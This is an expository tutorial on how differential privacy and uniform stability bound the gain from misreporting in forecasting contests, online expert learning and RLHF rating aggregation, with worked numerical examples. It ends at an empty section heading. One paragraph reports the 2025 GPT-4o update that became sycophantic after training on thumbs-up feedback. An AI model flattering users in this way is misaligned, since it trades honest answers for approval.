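# Differential privacy and algorithmic stability as sources of approximate incentive compatibility

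## Learning from people who care about the result

A rule that turns people's reports into a decision, such as a voting rule, an auction or a forecasting contest, is incentive compatible when nobody can do better by lying. Few useful rules meet this standard exactly, so economists and computer scientists also study rules that meet it approximately, where lying may help someone but not by much. Differential privacy and algorithmic stability offer one way to design such rules. Differential privacy, a standard from data protection, limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a procedure's possible results. Algorithmic stability, from machine learning theory, limits how much one training example can change what a learner does. Both limit each person's influence, and a person with little influence has little to gain by lying. According to Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential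 Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, McSherry and Talwar first suggested using privacy this way in 2007.

### Mechanisms and honest reports

A mechanism is a rule, possibly a random one, that takes a report from each person and produces an outcome. The report may be a forecast, a rating, a ranking or a comparison, and it may be dishonest. Each person has private information, such as what she believes or what she would like to happen. Her utility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good an outcome is for her, given that information. When the mechanism is random, she cares about her expected utility, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Roth notes that this assumes people are risk neutral, so a sure 0.5 is worth the same to them as a coin toss between 0 and 1.

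A dominant strategy is a way of reporting that does at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else reports. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, if honesty is a dominant strategy for every person. Write M for the mechanism, tᵢ for person i's honest report, rᵢ for any other report she could make, and r₋ᵢ for the reports of the others. Truthfulness then requires

E[uᵢ(M(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(M(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ))]

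for every i, every rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ. The last of these conditions does most of the work, because it frees people from having to guess what the others will do.

For example, a shop meets the requirement if it charges a fixed price of 40 and sells to anyone who reports a value of at least 40. A buyer who values the item at 50 gains 10 by reporting honestly. Reporting a higher value gains her nothing more, and reporting less than 40 loses her the purchase. A buyer who values the item at 30 could get it only by exaggerating, and would then overpay by 10. If the shop instead sets its price after reading the reports, buyers have a reason to understate their values, because their reports can change the price.

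### The experts problem

Online learning is the part of machine learning in which a learner makes a decision, sees how it turned out and then has to decide again. Its standard model of taking advice is the experts problem, with N experts and T rounds. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, set out a version with probability forecasts, in which each round runs as follows:

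1. Each expert forms a private belief about whether some event will happen, a probability between 0 and 1, and reports a probability to the learner.
2. The learner draws one expert at random, using probabilities that depend on the experts' past performance, and adopts that expert's report as its own.
3. The event happens or fails to happen. The learner and every expert incur a loss.
4. The learner adjusts its probabilities for the next round.

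A common loss is the quadratic one, (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This loss is proper, meaning that an expert who wants only to minimize her own expected loss should report her belief. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, while rounding up to 1 gives 0.3.

The learner cannot hope to do well in absolute terms, since all the experts may be bad. Its yardstick is regret, its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight:

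Regret = Σₜ ℓ(learner's forecast in round t, outcome) − minⱼ Σₜ ℓ(expert j's report in round t, outcome)

A learner is said to have "no regret", a slightly misleading term, if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When the experts do not report strategically, standard algorithms achieve regret of order √(T log N) with N experts, and no algorithm can improve on that order for general loss functions. Ignoring constants, this is about 152 for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, or 0.015 per round. With 1,000 experts it rises only to about 263.

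If experts misreport their beliefs, a learner can have low regret and still predict badly. Suppose the events are fair coin tosses, and every expert believes 0.5 but reports 1. The learner loses about 0.5 per round whichever expert it follows. The best expert's reports lose the same amount, so the learner's regret is zero, even though honest reports would have lost only 0.25 per round. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) therefore judge a learner by its belief regret, which compares its loss with that of the best expert's beliefs instead of that expert's reports. In the coin-toss example, belief regret is about T/4 over T rounds, so the average per round doesn't shrink as T grows. The two measures are equal when the mechanism is truthful and the experts are honest.

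### Why the best forecaster may lie

An expert who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to misreport under a proper loss, but many forecasters also care whether the learner picks them. The Good Judgment Project, a competitor in a US government forecasting contest, gave its top 2 per cent the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their conference travel. The website FiveThirtyEight scored pollsters publicly, and its scores tracked the weight each pollster had in its election forecasts. Freeman and colleagues use both as examples of forecasters competing for influence or status. Some experts may want the learner to choose them in the next round. Others, as Komiyama and colleagues allow, may care about any later round, or only about a prize at the end.

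The obvious rule, giving such a prize to the forecaster with the highest total score, can go wrong. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A single event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Each forecaster's score is 1 minus the quadratic loss.

| Forecaster | Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
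|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Charlie | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Alice, if she lies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Alice has the best forecast and the best expected score, but she cannot win by reporting truthfully, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it does not. If she reports 1 instead, she beats Bob whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning from 0 to 0.5 but lowers her expected score by a third. Her incentive to misreport comes from the single prize, which makes only the order of the scores count, and not from the scoring rule. If the organiser had paid each forecaster her own score, Alice would have done best by telling the truth.

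Alice's problem can arise even with a single rival. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and faces one opponent, who reports 0.9. If she reports honestly, she thinks her chance of winning is 0.2, because she wins only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting anything above 0.9 raises that chance to 0.8, because she then wins if the event happens.

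The same problem arose in a well-known contest with thousands of forecasts per entrant, even though a contest over many events leaves less to luck than a contest over one. March Mania 2017, on the data-science site Kaggle, asked for a win probability in every possible pairing of the 68 teams in the US college basketball tournament. Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 binary events, although a 68-team knockout has only 67 games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained his method in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote. He modelled the games and what his competitors would probably submit, and then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Frongillo and colleagues call this an admission that he skewed his true predictions.

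Nobody can tell from one tournament whether the skew won it for him. Landgraf thought luck played a big part, and for the following year he gave himself about a 4 per cent chance of a top-three finish, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, a page by his employer. The organiser is worse off whether or not the trick works, because an entrant who plays this way aims for something other than accuracy in his forecasts and models his rivals in time he could have spent on basketball.

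Algorithms for the experts problem respond less sharply to scores than a winner-take-all prize does. Multiplicative Weights gives each expert a probability that grows exponentially with her total score, so a slightly better score earns a slightly better chance. Even so, it is not truthful. Freeman and colleagues take an expert who believes 0.5 in the first round while all her rivals report 0, and show that she improves her chance of selection in the second round by reporting a little more than 0.5. Her chance depends on her rivals' weights as well as her own. If the event happens, her rivals all do badly and a good score raises her chance more, so she shades her report towards the event. But with three experts and a learning rate (the number that sets how strongly scores affect the probabilities) of 0.1, her best report is only about 0.51, and it raises her chance of selection by less than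 two in a million, compared with a half for Alice's lie.

### Experts and raters

The forecasters so far are all experts, meaning people who make claims about events whose outcomes are later observed and who want the learner to select them. Much of machine learning relies instead on raters, who state preferences that no later event will confirm or refute and who want the trained system to suit them.

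The main setting for raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting chatbots to people's judgments. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on this model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater her own reward function and defines her utility as the average reward it assigns to the trained chatbot's behaviour. The paper proves that two existing methods for combining diverse raters are not truthful. Under one of them, a single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else shifts the whole result in her favour by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers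 that nobody, including her, cares about.

People can also gain by exaggerating their preferences in ordinary pooled RLHF. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the trained system responding to the intensity of each person's reported preferences. The system's measured effect is a weighted average of the effects that each person's reports would have had alone. Similarly, if a household sets its thermostat to the average of everyone's requests, someone who wants 22 degrees when the others ask for less may get closer to 22 by asking for 30.

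These theorems describe what hypothetical raters could do, and Kleine Buening and colleagues give no real example comparable to Landgraf. There is better evidence that ratings can change a deployed chatbot's behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more flattering, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the new signal as one likely contributor among several. Users were apparently just clicking on what they liked, and nothing in the account suggests that they were gaming the system.

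Someone who appears to be doing a rater's job can be an expert if outcomes later show whether their reports were right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies workers who compare two chatbot answers about, say, whether a route is congested. The comparisons have the same format as in RLHF, but road sensors later reveal which answer was right, and the platform can lower the weight of a worker who is repeatedly wrong. There is no such check on whether a chatbot should be blunt or tactful. A learner that relies on raters therefore has no track record it can use to penalize them, so results about honest reporting that depend on scoring people against outcomes do not apply.

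The meaning of honesty is also less clear for a rater than for an expert, who only has to report her belief. A rater has to report her preference, and she may not have one until somebody asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations are answers people made up on the spot. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The theory of truthful mechanisms does not help with this kind of error, because it assumes that each rater has a preference and deals only with whether she has a reason to hide it.

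### A thousand raters and three behaviours

Suppose a company asks 1,000 raters how its chatbot should respond when a user wants its opinion on a contested political question. The chatbot could lay out the main positions without taking sides (call this balanced), give a view with reasons (opinionated), or decline to discuss the matter (silent). Each rater picks one. A behaviour's score is the number of raters who pick it, and the company makes the behaviour with the highest score the default for everyone.

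OpenAI ran a real exercise of about this size, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). Roughly 1,000 people living in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses to prompts where the ideal behaviour may be subjective. OpenAI used the rankings to draft changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and then reviewed the drafts internally. A participant's ranking therefore didn't directly affect the result, whereas in the imagined case the count decides it.

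Suppose one rater, Rosa, gets utility 1 if silent wins, 0.6 if balanced wins and 0 if opinionated wins. The other 999 raters split 430 for balanced, 430 for opinionated and 139 for silent. If Rosa honestly names silent, a coin toss breaks the tie between the two leaders, and her expected utility is 0.3. If she names balanced, it wins and she gets 0.6. Lying gains her 0.3, which is a lot for one rater in a thousand. She gains the same amount if opinionated leads balanced by exactly one vote among the other raters, because naming balanced then creates a tie. With silent this far behind, she cannot gain by lying at any other margin between the two leaders.

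Plain counting thus gives a single report either no effect or a very large one, so a rater who suspects a close vote has a reason to lie. A random rule could instead let each vote shift the three probabilities slightly, whatever the split. The same choice arises when the learner with experts turns scores into probabilities. If each report's effect is limited in this way, how much can anyone still gain by lying? And how much does the limit increase the learner's regret, or how often the company ends up with a behaviour that fewer of its raters wanted?

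## What it means for one report to have bounded influence

One report's influence on a random outcome is how much changing that report alone changes the probability of each possible result. Differential privacy limits the ratio between the probabilities before and after the change. It was developed to protect data, but its definition does not require the data to be secret. *Online Learning via the Differential Privacy Lens* (Abernethy, Jung and colleagues, 2017) describes it as "less about privacy and more about algorithmic stability".

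### Differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single unit of data, which for now is one person's report. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so changing one report cannot raise or lower the probability of any event by more than a factor of e^ε. For small ε, this factor is about 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1 it is 1.105, so a probability of 0.2 can rise to at most 0.221.

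Some authors call two datasets neighbours when one contains an extra person's report and they are otherwise identical. Roth instead calls them neighbours when they differ by replacing one report with another, which suits mechanisms better because a person who lies still submits a report. Replacing a report is the same as removing one and adding another, so a mechanism that is ε-private under the first convention is 2ε-private under the second.

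A deterministic rule meets the definition only if it ignores the reports. If two sets of reports lead to different outcomes, we can change the first set into the second one report at a time. The outcome must change at some step, where a single report raises the probability of some outcome from 0 to 1. In a majority vote, this happens at a near-tie. Majority vote fails the definition even though near-ties are rare, because the definition covers every pair of neighbours, however unlikely.

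(ε, δ)-differential privacy weakens the condition above, known as pure differential privacy, by adding a small number δ to its right-hand side. In data protection, δ has to be far smaller than 1/n for n people, since a δ of 1/n would permit a procedure that publishes one random person's entire record. A δ of that size is much less worrying if the concern is influence. Suppose the company with 1,000 raters picks one of them at random and adopts whatever behaviour she names. Each rater then controls the outcome with probability 0.001, and the rule satisfies the weaker definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. The rule is not purely private for any ε. If only one rater names "silent" and she switches to another behaviour, the probability of "silent" falls from 0.001 to 0, and no finite multiple of 0 is as large as 0.001.

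### Adding noise to an average

The simplest way to make a number private is to add random noise to it. The amount of noise depends on the number's sensitivity, which is the most it can change when one report changes. The mean of 1,000 ratings between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 0.001, because one rater can change the total by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with a density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01.

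Let m be the mean with one version of a report and m′ the mean with another. The density at any published value z is proportional to e^(−|z − m|/b) in the first case and e^(−|z − m′|/b) in the second. The distances |z − m| and |z − m′| differ by at most 0.001, so the ratio of the densities is at most e^(0.001/0.01) = e^0.1.

This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014 and exceeds 0.03 in either direction only 5 per cent of the time. If the raters are a random sample from a larger population and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the sampling error of the mean is about 0.009. The noise raises the total error to about 0.017. With 10,000 raters, the noise would be ten times smaller at the same ε.

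The same method works for the vote on the three chatbot behaviours. When Rosa moves her vote from silent to balanced, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the counts have a combined sensitivity of 2. Adding Laplace noise of scale 20 to each count gives ε = 0.1, and the company then picks the behaviour with the highest noisy count. If balanced and opinionated are tied at 430 votes, Rosa's switch raises the probability of balanced winning from 0.5 to about 0.51, compared with 0.5 to 1 under plain counting. However, the noise can also make a clear favourite lose. A behaviour that leads by 60 votes still loses to the runner-up about 6 per cent of the time.

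Picking the highest noisy count is post-processing, a further calculation that uses only the private result. Post-processing cannot weaken differential privacy. If g is the further calculation, then g(M(D)) falls in a set S exactly when M(D) falls in the set of results that g maps into S, and the definition already covers that set. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) relies heavily on this property in statistics, including for data that isn't about people. In RLHF, a developer who fits a private reward model can therefore train a chatbot on it without increasing any rater's ε, as long as the training doesn't use the raw comparisons.

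### The largest change in a probability

People deciding whether to lie will care about how far a probability moves as well as about the ratio. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes:

d(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

Pure differential privacy puts an exact limit on this distance. Let S be the set with the largest difference, let p and q be its probabilities under two neighbouring datasets, with p at least as large as q, and let d = p − q. The definition gives p ≤ e^ε q, so d ≤ (e^ε − 1)q. For the outcomes outside S it gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p), so d ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − p). Adding the two inequalities gives

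2d ≤ (e^ε − 1)(q + 1 − p) = (e^ε − 1)(1 − d)

and solving for d gives

d ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For small ε the limit is about ε/2, so at ε = 0.1 no report can change the probability of anything by more than 0.05. Many papers use the looser limit e^ε − 1, which is about twice as large when ε is small and exceeds 1, and so is useless, once ε passes 0.69. For the weaker definition, Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, give the limit (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

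*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) treats privacy as a limit on how well an observer who sees the outcome can guess which of two reports a rater submitted. Differential privacy is equivalent to a restriction on the observer's chances of mistaking each report for the other, which cannot both be small. If the two reports were equally likely to begin with, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the outcome distributions under the two reports. At ε = 0.1 this probability is at most 52.5 per cent, because changing the report changes the distribution of outcomes only slightly.

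Randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, shows that the limit tanh(ε/2) cannot be improved. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads lets a second toss decide between yes and no. A respondent then says yes with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and their difference is 1/2, which equals tanh(ε/2).

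For any other ε, the respondent gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. *Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with the Subsampled and Aggregated Randomized Response Mechanism* (2022) states the standard result that this is exactly ε-differentially private. At ε = 0.1, the respondent says yes with probability 0.525 if the true answer is yes and 0.475 if it is no.

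### Who adds the noise

Randomised response is an example of local privacy, in which each person randomises her own data before handing it over. The Laplace mechanism is normally central, so a trusted organisation collects the true reports and adds noise to the result. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes the local setting as stronger, since nobody has to trust the organisation with raw data.

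The extra protection greatly reduces accuracy. Suppose 1,000 raters answer a yes/no question by randomised response at ε = 0.1. Each answer is barely more informative than a coin toss, and the company's estimate of the share who would say yes has a standard deviation of about 0.32. With the central Laplace mechanism, the standard deviation is 0.014 at the same ε. Randomised response would need about 500,000 raters to match that.

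Local noise also lets dishonest raters gain influence by skipping the randomisation. To correct for the random answers, the company must multiply differences in the data it receives by 20. If a rater tampers with the software and sends her answer without randomising it, switching that answer moves the estimate by 0.02, whereas a rater who follows the procedure moves it by only 0.001 on average when she changes her true answer. Under central privacy a rater cannot avoid the noise, because the company adds it after she has reported. A company that worries more about manipulation than secrecy therefore has good reason to prefer the central version.

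### One comparison, one round or one person

A value of ε means little unless we know the protected unit, which is whatever may differ between two neighbouring datasets. In Abernethy and colleagues' work on online learning, neighbouring sequences of losses differ in one round. A developer who collects comparisons for a reward model might protect each comparison separately. User-level privacy, as Zareian Jahromi and colleagues describe it for model training, protects everything one person contributed.

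A guarantee for a small unit also gives some protection against a change in several units. A change in k units can be made one unit at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so all k steps together multiply it by at most e^(kε). *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) applies this bound to coalitions of k people who plan their reports together, and it applies equally to one rater who submits k comparisons. If a mechanism protects each comparison at ε = 0.1, a rater who submits 200 of them is protected at ε = 20.

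| Units that change, each at ε = 0.1 | Combined ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Largest change in a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 0.987 |
| 200 | 20 | 485 million | over 0.99999999 |

An ε of 20 gives no meaningful protection, and the calculation behind it isn't overly pessimistic. Suppose five people supplied the 1,000 ratings in the earlier example, 200 each. One of them could then move the mean by 0.2, and noise of scale 0.01 would barely hide that change. To reduce that person's ε to 0.1, the company would need noise of scale 2 on a mean that lies between 0 and 1. It would do better to collect one rating from each of 1,000 people, or at least to cap the number each person can submit.

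The additional δ in the weaker definition can grow even faster. For k units it can reach k × e^((k − 1)ε) × δ, so a rater with 200 comparisons has no guarantee at ε = 0.1, even if δ is one in a billion. The guarantee also weakens over time when a mechanism publishes a new outcome every round, because each report has more chances to have an effect.

### Stability without noise

Machine learning theorists have their own measure of influence, uniform stability, which they developed to study generalization. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved that a learner's error on its training examples is a good guide to its error on new ones when no single training example has much influence. A learner is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example changes its loss on any example by at most β. (Their definition removes an example instead. If removal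 changes the loss by at most β, replacement changes it by at most 2β.) For a randomized learner, the definition applies to the expected loss.

One report can sometimes move the median as far as the scale allows, even though statisticians often choose the median because a few extreme values can't move it far. Suppose 1,001 people rate a behaviour from 0 to 1, with 501 giving it 1 and 500 giving it 0. The median is 1. If one of the 501 switches to 0, the median falls to 0, the largest change possible. The median resists outliers when many ratings lie close to the middle, but here every rating is 0 or 1.

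The median is also the number w with the smallest average distance |w − x| from the ratings x. Finding it is thus a case of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing whatever has the lowest average loss on the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that this method is not stable in general. It becomes stable with regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme answers. For the ratings, choose w to minimise

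(1/n) Σᵢ |w − xᵢ| + λ(w − 0.5)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Replacing one rating changes the slope of the first term by at most 2/n. The slope of the penalty increases by 2λ for every unit that w moves, so w has to move by at most (2/n)/(2λ) = 1/(λn) to restore the balance. With λ = 0.1 and 1,001 ratings this is about 0.01. The switch that took the median from 1 to 0 now takes w from 0.505 to 0.495. The distortion is modest too, because w is equal to the median again once 55 per cent of the raters are on one side.

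The loss |w − x| on any rating changes by at most as much as w does, so β is also at most 1/(λn). Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a general result of this kind for convex losses with a penalty on the squared size of the learner's prediction function. If the loss changes by at most σ per unit of prediction and κ bounds the size of the inputs, removing one of n examples changes the loss by at most σ²κ²/(2λn). Doubling this bound to cover replacing an example, and setting σ and κ to 1, gives 1/(λn) again. The result covers standard methods such as support vector machines and regularised least squares, which are stable without added noise. It does not cover neural networks, the usual choice for reward models, because their training problems are not convex.

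### Which property implies which

A low total variation distance does not imply pure differential privacy. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) observes that a mechanism is (0, δ)-private exactly when the total variation distance between its output distributions on neighbouring inputs is at most δ. The company that follows one random rater has a distance of only 0.001, but it does not satisfy pure differential privacy for any finite ε. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result that a limit on total variation cannot be converted into a value of ε.

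Differential privacy implies uniform stability. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss under two distributions differs by at most the total variation distance between them, so β is at most tanh(ε/2). *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) proves the looser bound β ≤ e^ε − 1. Privacy is often an inefficient way to obtain stability. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses the same implication but notes that privacy strong enough to make it useful may be impractical. To guarantee a β of 0.01 through privacy, a mechanism needs an ε of about 0.02, while the regularised median achieves the same β without randomness. A learner can also be much more stable than its level of privacy suggests. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) finds this for ensembling, which averages a learner's results over many random variations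 of its data.

Uniform stability does not imply differential privacy. The regularised median is deterministic, so an observer who knows the other ratings can tell 0.505 from 0.495 with certainty, and the total variation distance is 1. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) gives a more extreme counterexample, a learner that has β = 0 but is still not private, which is possible because β measures only changes in the loss. A learner could make the same prediction every time and still store one rater's report in a part of the model that has no effect on predictions.

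That gap matters for incentives when somebody turns a stable score into a decision. Suppose the company adopts the behaviour if w is at least 0.5. The move from 0.505 to 0.495 reverses the decision, so a single rater has as much power as in a plain majority vote. Uniform stability, unlike differential privacy, does not survive post-processing. Bousquet and Elisseeff had the same problem with classification. When a deterministic classifier's answer counts as either right or wrong, β can only be 0 or 1. They used a smoother loss, which treats a score close to the threshold as partly wrong. This restores their guarantee about errors on new examples, but one report can still flip the decision.

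To limit a rater's influence on the decision itself, the company can add noise to w before applying the threshold. Since w has a sensitivity of about 0.01, Laplace noise of scale 0.1 gives ε = 0.1. The company then adopts the behaviour with probability 0.524 when w is 0.505 and with probability 0.476 when w is 0.495, a difference just below the limit of 0.05. Regularisation still helps, because the plain median has a sensitivity of 1 and would need noise of scale 10 for the same guarantee.

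## Why bounded influence limits the gain from lying

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that a differentially private mechanism gives everyone little incentive to lie, whatever their utility functions and whatever the others report. The proof turns the limit on how much one person's report can change each outcome's probability into a limit on how much it can change that person's expected utility.

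### From probabilities to expected utility

Fix the reports of everyone except Rosa, the rater who prefers silent. Let D be the dataset in which she is honest and D′ the one in which she lies. These datasets are neighbours, so her lie multiplies the probability of each outcome o by at most e^ε. Her expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability times its utility u(o). If no utility is negative, each term grows by at most the factor e^ε, and so does the sum:

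E[u(M(D′))] = Σₒ u(o) Pr[M(D′) = o] ≤ Σₒ u(o) e^ε Pr[M(D) = o] = e^ε E[u(M(D))]

At ε = 0.1, lying raises an agent's expected utility by at most 10.5 per cent. Roth points out that the converse also holds. When the utility function is 1 on some set of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, the inequality becomes the definition of differential privacy.

When utilities lie between 0 and 1, we can also limit the difference. Let U be her expected utility if she is honest and V her expected utility if she lies, so that V ≤ e^ε U. The shortfall 1 − u is never negative either, so the same inequality with the datasets swapped gives 1 − U ≤ e^ε(1 − V). Rearranging the two,

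V − U ≤ (e^ε − 1)U and V − U ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − V)

These have the same form as the two inequalities that limited the change in a probability, so adding them gives the same result:

V − U ≤ tanh(ε/2)

A mechanism is gain-approximately truthful when no misreport raises anyone's expected utility by more than a stated small amount. Every ε-private mechanism has this property, with a bound of tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.1, for example, no one can gain more than 0.05 by lying.

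A lie can gain the full tanh(ε/2) if one person's randomised response decides the outcome and she wants the opposite of her honest answer to win. The literature mostly uses looser limits with shorter proofs. At ε = 0.1, Roth's limit of ε is 0.1, and Pai and Roth's limit of 2ε is 0.2. Avigad's lecture slides on the 2007 paper, titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2008), give a limit of e^ε − 1, which is 0.105.

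The intermediate inequalities are tighter for people who expect to do very badly or very well. At ε = 0.1, someone whose honest expected utility is 0.02 can gain at most 0.0021, and someone whose honest expected utility is 0.98 can gain at most 0.0019. Only a person with an honest expected utility near one half could gain close to 0.05.

The weaker definition, with its additional δ, needs a slightly different proof, because adding up outcome by outcome would count δ once for every outcome. We can instead write the expected utility as the average, over all thresholds s between 0 and 1, of the probability that u exceeds s. A lie raises each of these probabilities to at most e^ε times its old value plus δ, and the same is true of their average, so V ≤ e^ε U + δ. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so the gain is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), the limit already given for probabilities,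 which is about ε/2 + δ when both are small. For the company that follows one rater chosen at random from a thousand, this limit is 0.001. The true gain is zero, because a rater's report matters only if the company picks her, and then she does best to name her favourite.

Uniform stability limits the gain for a narrower class of people. Suppose the company publishes the regularised median w of 1,001 ratings, and a rater whose honest rating is x has utility 1 − |w − x|. No report can move w by more than about 0.01, so she cannot gain more than that by lying. More generally, if someone's utility changes by at most L for each unit change in the learner's loss on an example she cares about, or in an average of such losses, she gains at most Lβ. These limits don't cover utilities that jump. If the company applies a threshold to w, a rater who cares only about the decision can still gain the full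 1.

### What the argument takes for granted

The proof for private mechanisms uses bounded utility, and Roth warns that the multiplicative bound fails when utilities can be negative. For example, a fair coin toss between +1 and −1 has an expected utility of 0. A lie that shifts the odds slightly toward +1 makes the expected utility positive, which exceeds any multiple of 0. The additive bound still holds, but it grows with the range of utilities. For utilities between a and b, the gain from lying is at most (b − a) × tanh(ε/2). Nissim and Xiao's *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* gives a bound of 2(e^ε − 1) for utilities between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.1, this is 0.21, about twice the exact limit of 0.1.

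Scoring everyone's outcomes from 0 to 1 also hides how much they have at stake. At ε = 0.1, one report can improve anyone's average outcome by at most 0.05. For a firm that would earn an extra million dollars if a chatbot's default behaviour suited its products, that is up to 50,000 dollars. The same limit applies to a rater with a mild preference about tone, for whom the full scale may be worth only a few dollars.

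A second assumption is that people care only about the outcome. This can include caring about its later consequences, such as how customers or rivals respond. As long as those consequences depend on Rosa's report only through the published outcome, they count as post-processing, and u can account for all the consequences she expects.

The limit does not cover anything she gets from the report itself. A rater paid per comparison can save time by clicking at random, and a smaller ε does not reduce that saving. She may also mind what the outcome reveals about her. Nissim and Xiao give the example of a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but the price reveals what the runner-up was willing to pay, and a bidder who dislikes that may misreport or stay away. In one of their models, a person's privacy loss is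 at most pε, where p measures how much she values privacy. She can then gain at most tanh(ε/2) + pε by lying, so reducing ε weakens both her motive to influence the outcome and her motive to protect her privacy.

The limit does not require risk neutrality about money. It holds for every bounded utility function, including that of someone who dislikes gambling with money, provided we measure her utility by what the money is worth to her. It can fail for people who don't judge a mechanism by its expected utility. Someone who only wants her preferred behaviour to be more likely than not would regard a move from 0.475 to 0.525 as a complete success. But someone who judges a mechanism by its worst possible outcome gains nothing by lying to a purely private one, because an outcome that is possible under one report is possible under all of them. The deterministic limit from uniform stability does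 not involve probabilities, so attitudes to risk don't affect it.

### Groups that lie together

The last assumption is that only one unit of data changes. If k people coordinate their lies, the probability of any outcome can change by up to a factor of e^(kε), as the previous section showed. The proof for one person then works with kε in place of ε, so each member of the group can gain at most tanh(kε/2). The same limit applies to an outsider who bribes k raters, and to a single rater who submits k separately protected reports.

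| People who lie together | Most that one member can gain at ε = 0.1 | Most that all members can gain in total | ε needed to keep each member's gain to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 49 | 0.002 |

Avigad notes that payments within the group do not change its total utility. The sum of k utilities lies between 0 and k, so the group's total gain is at most k × tanh(kε/2). For small groups, this bound grows roughly with the square of k, because each extra member adds influence and has her own utility to improve.

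An exactly truthful mechanism may offer no protection against groups that lie together. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 10, 9 and 2. If the bidder who values it at 9 agrees to bid 2, the winner pays 2 instead of 9, and the pair can split the 7 saved. Neither could have gained by lying alone. Differential privacy gives some protection against groups without extra design work, although at ε = 0.1 it is weak for a group of ten and negligible for a group of fifty.

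### When each person receives her own outcome

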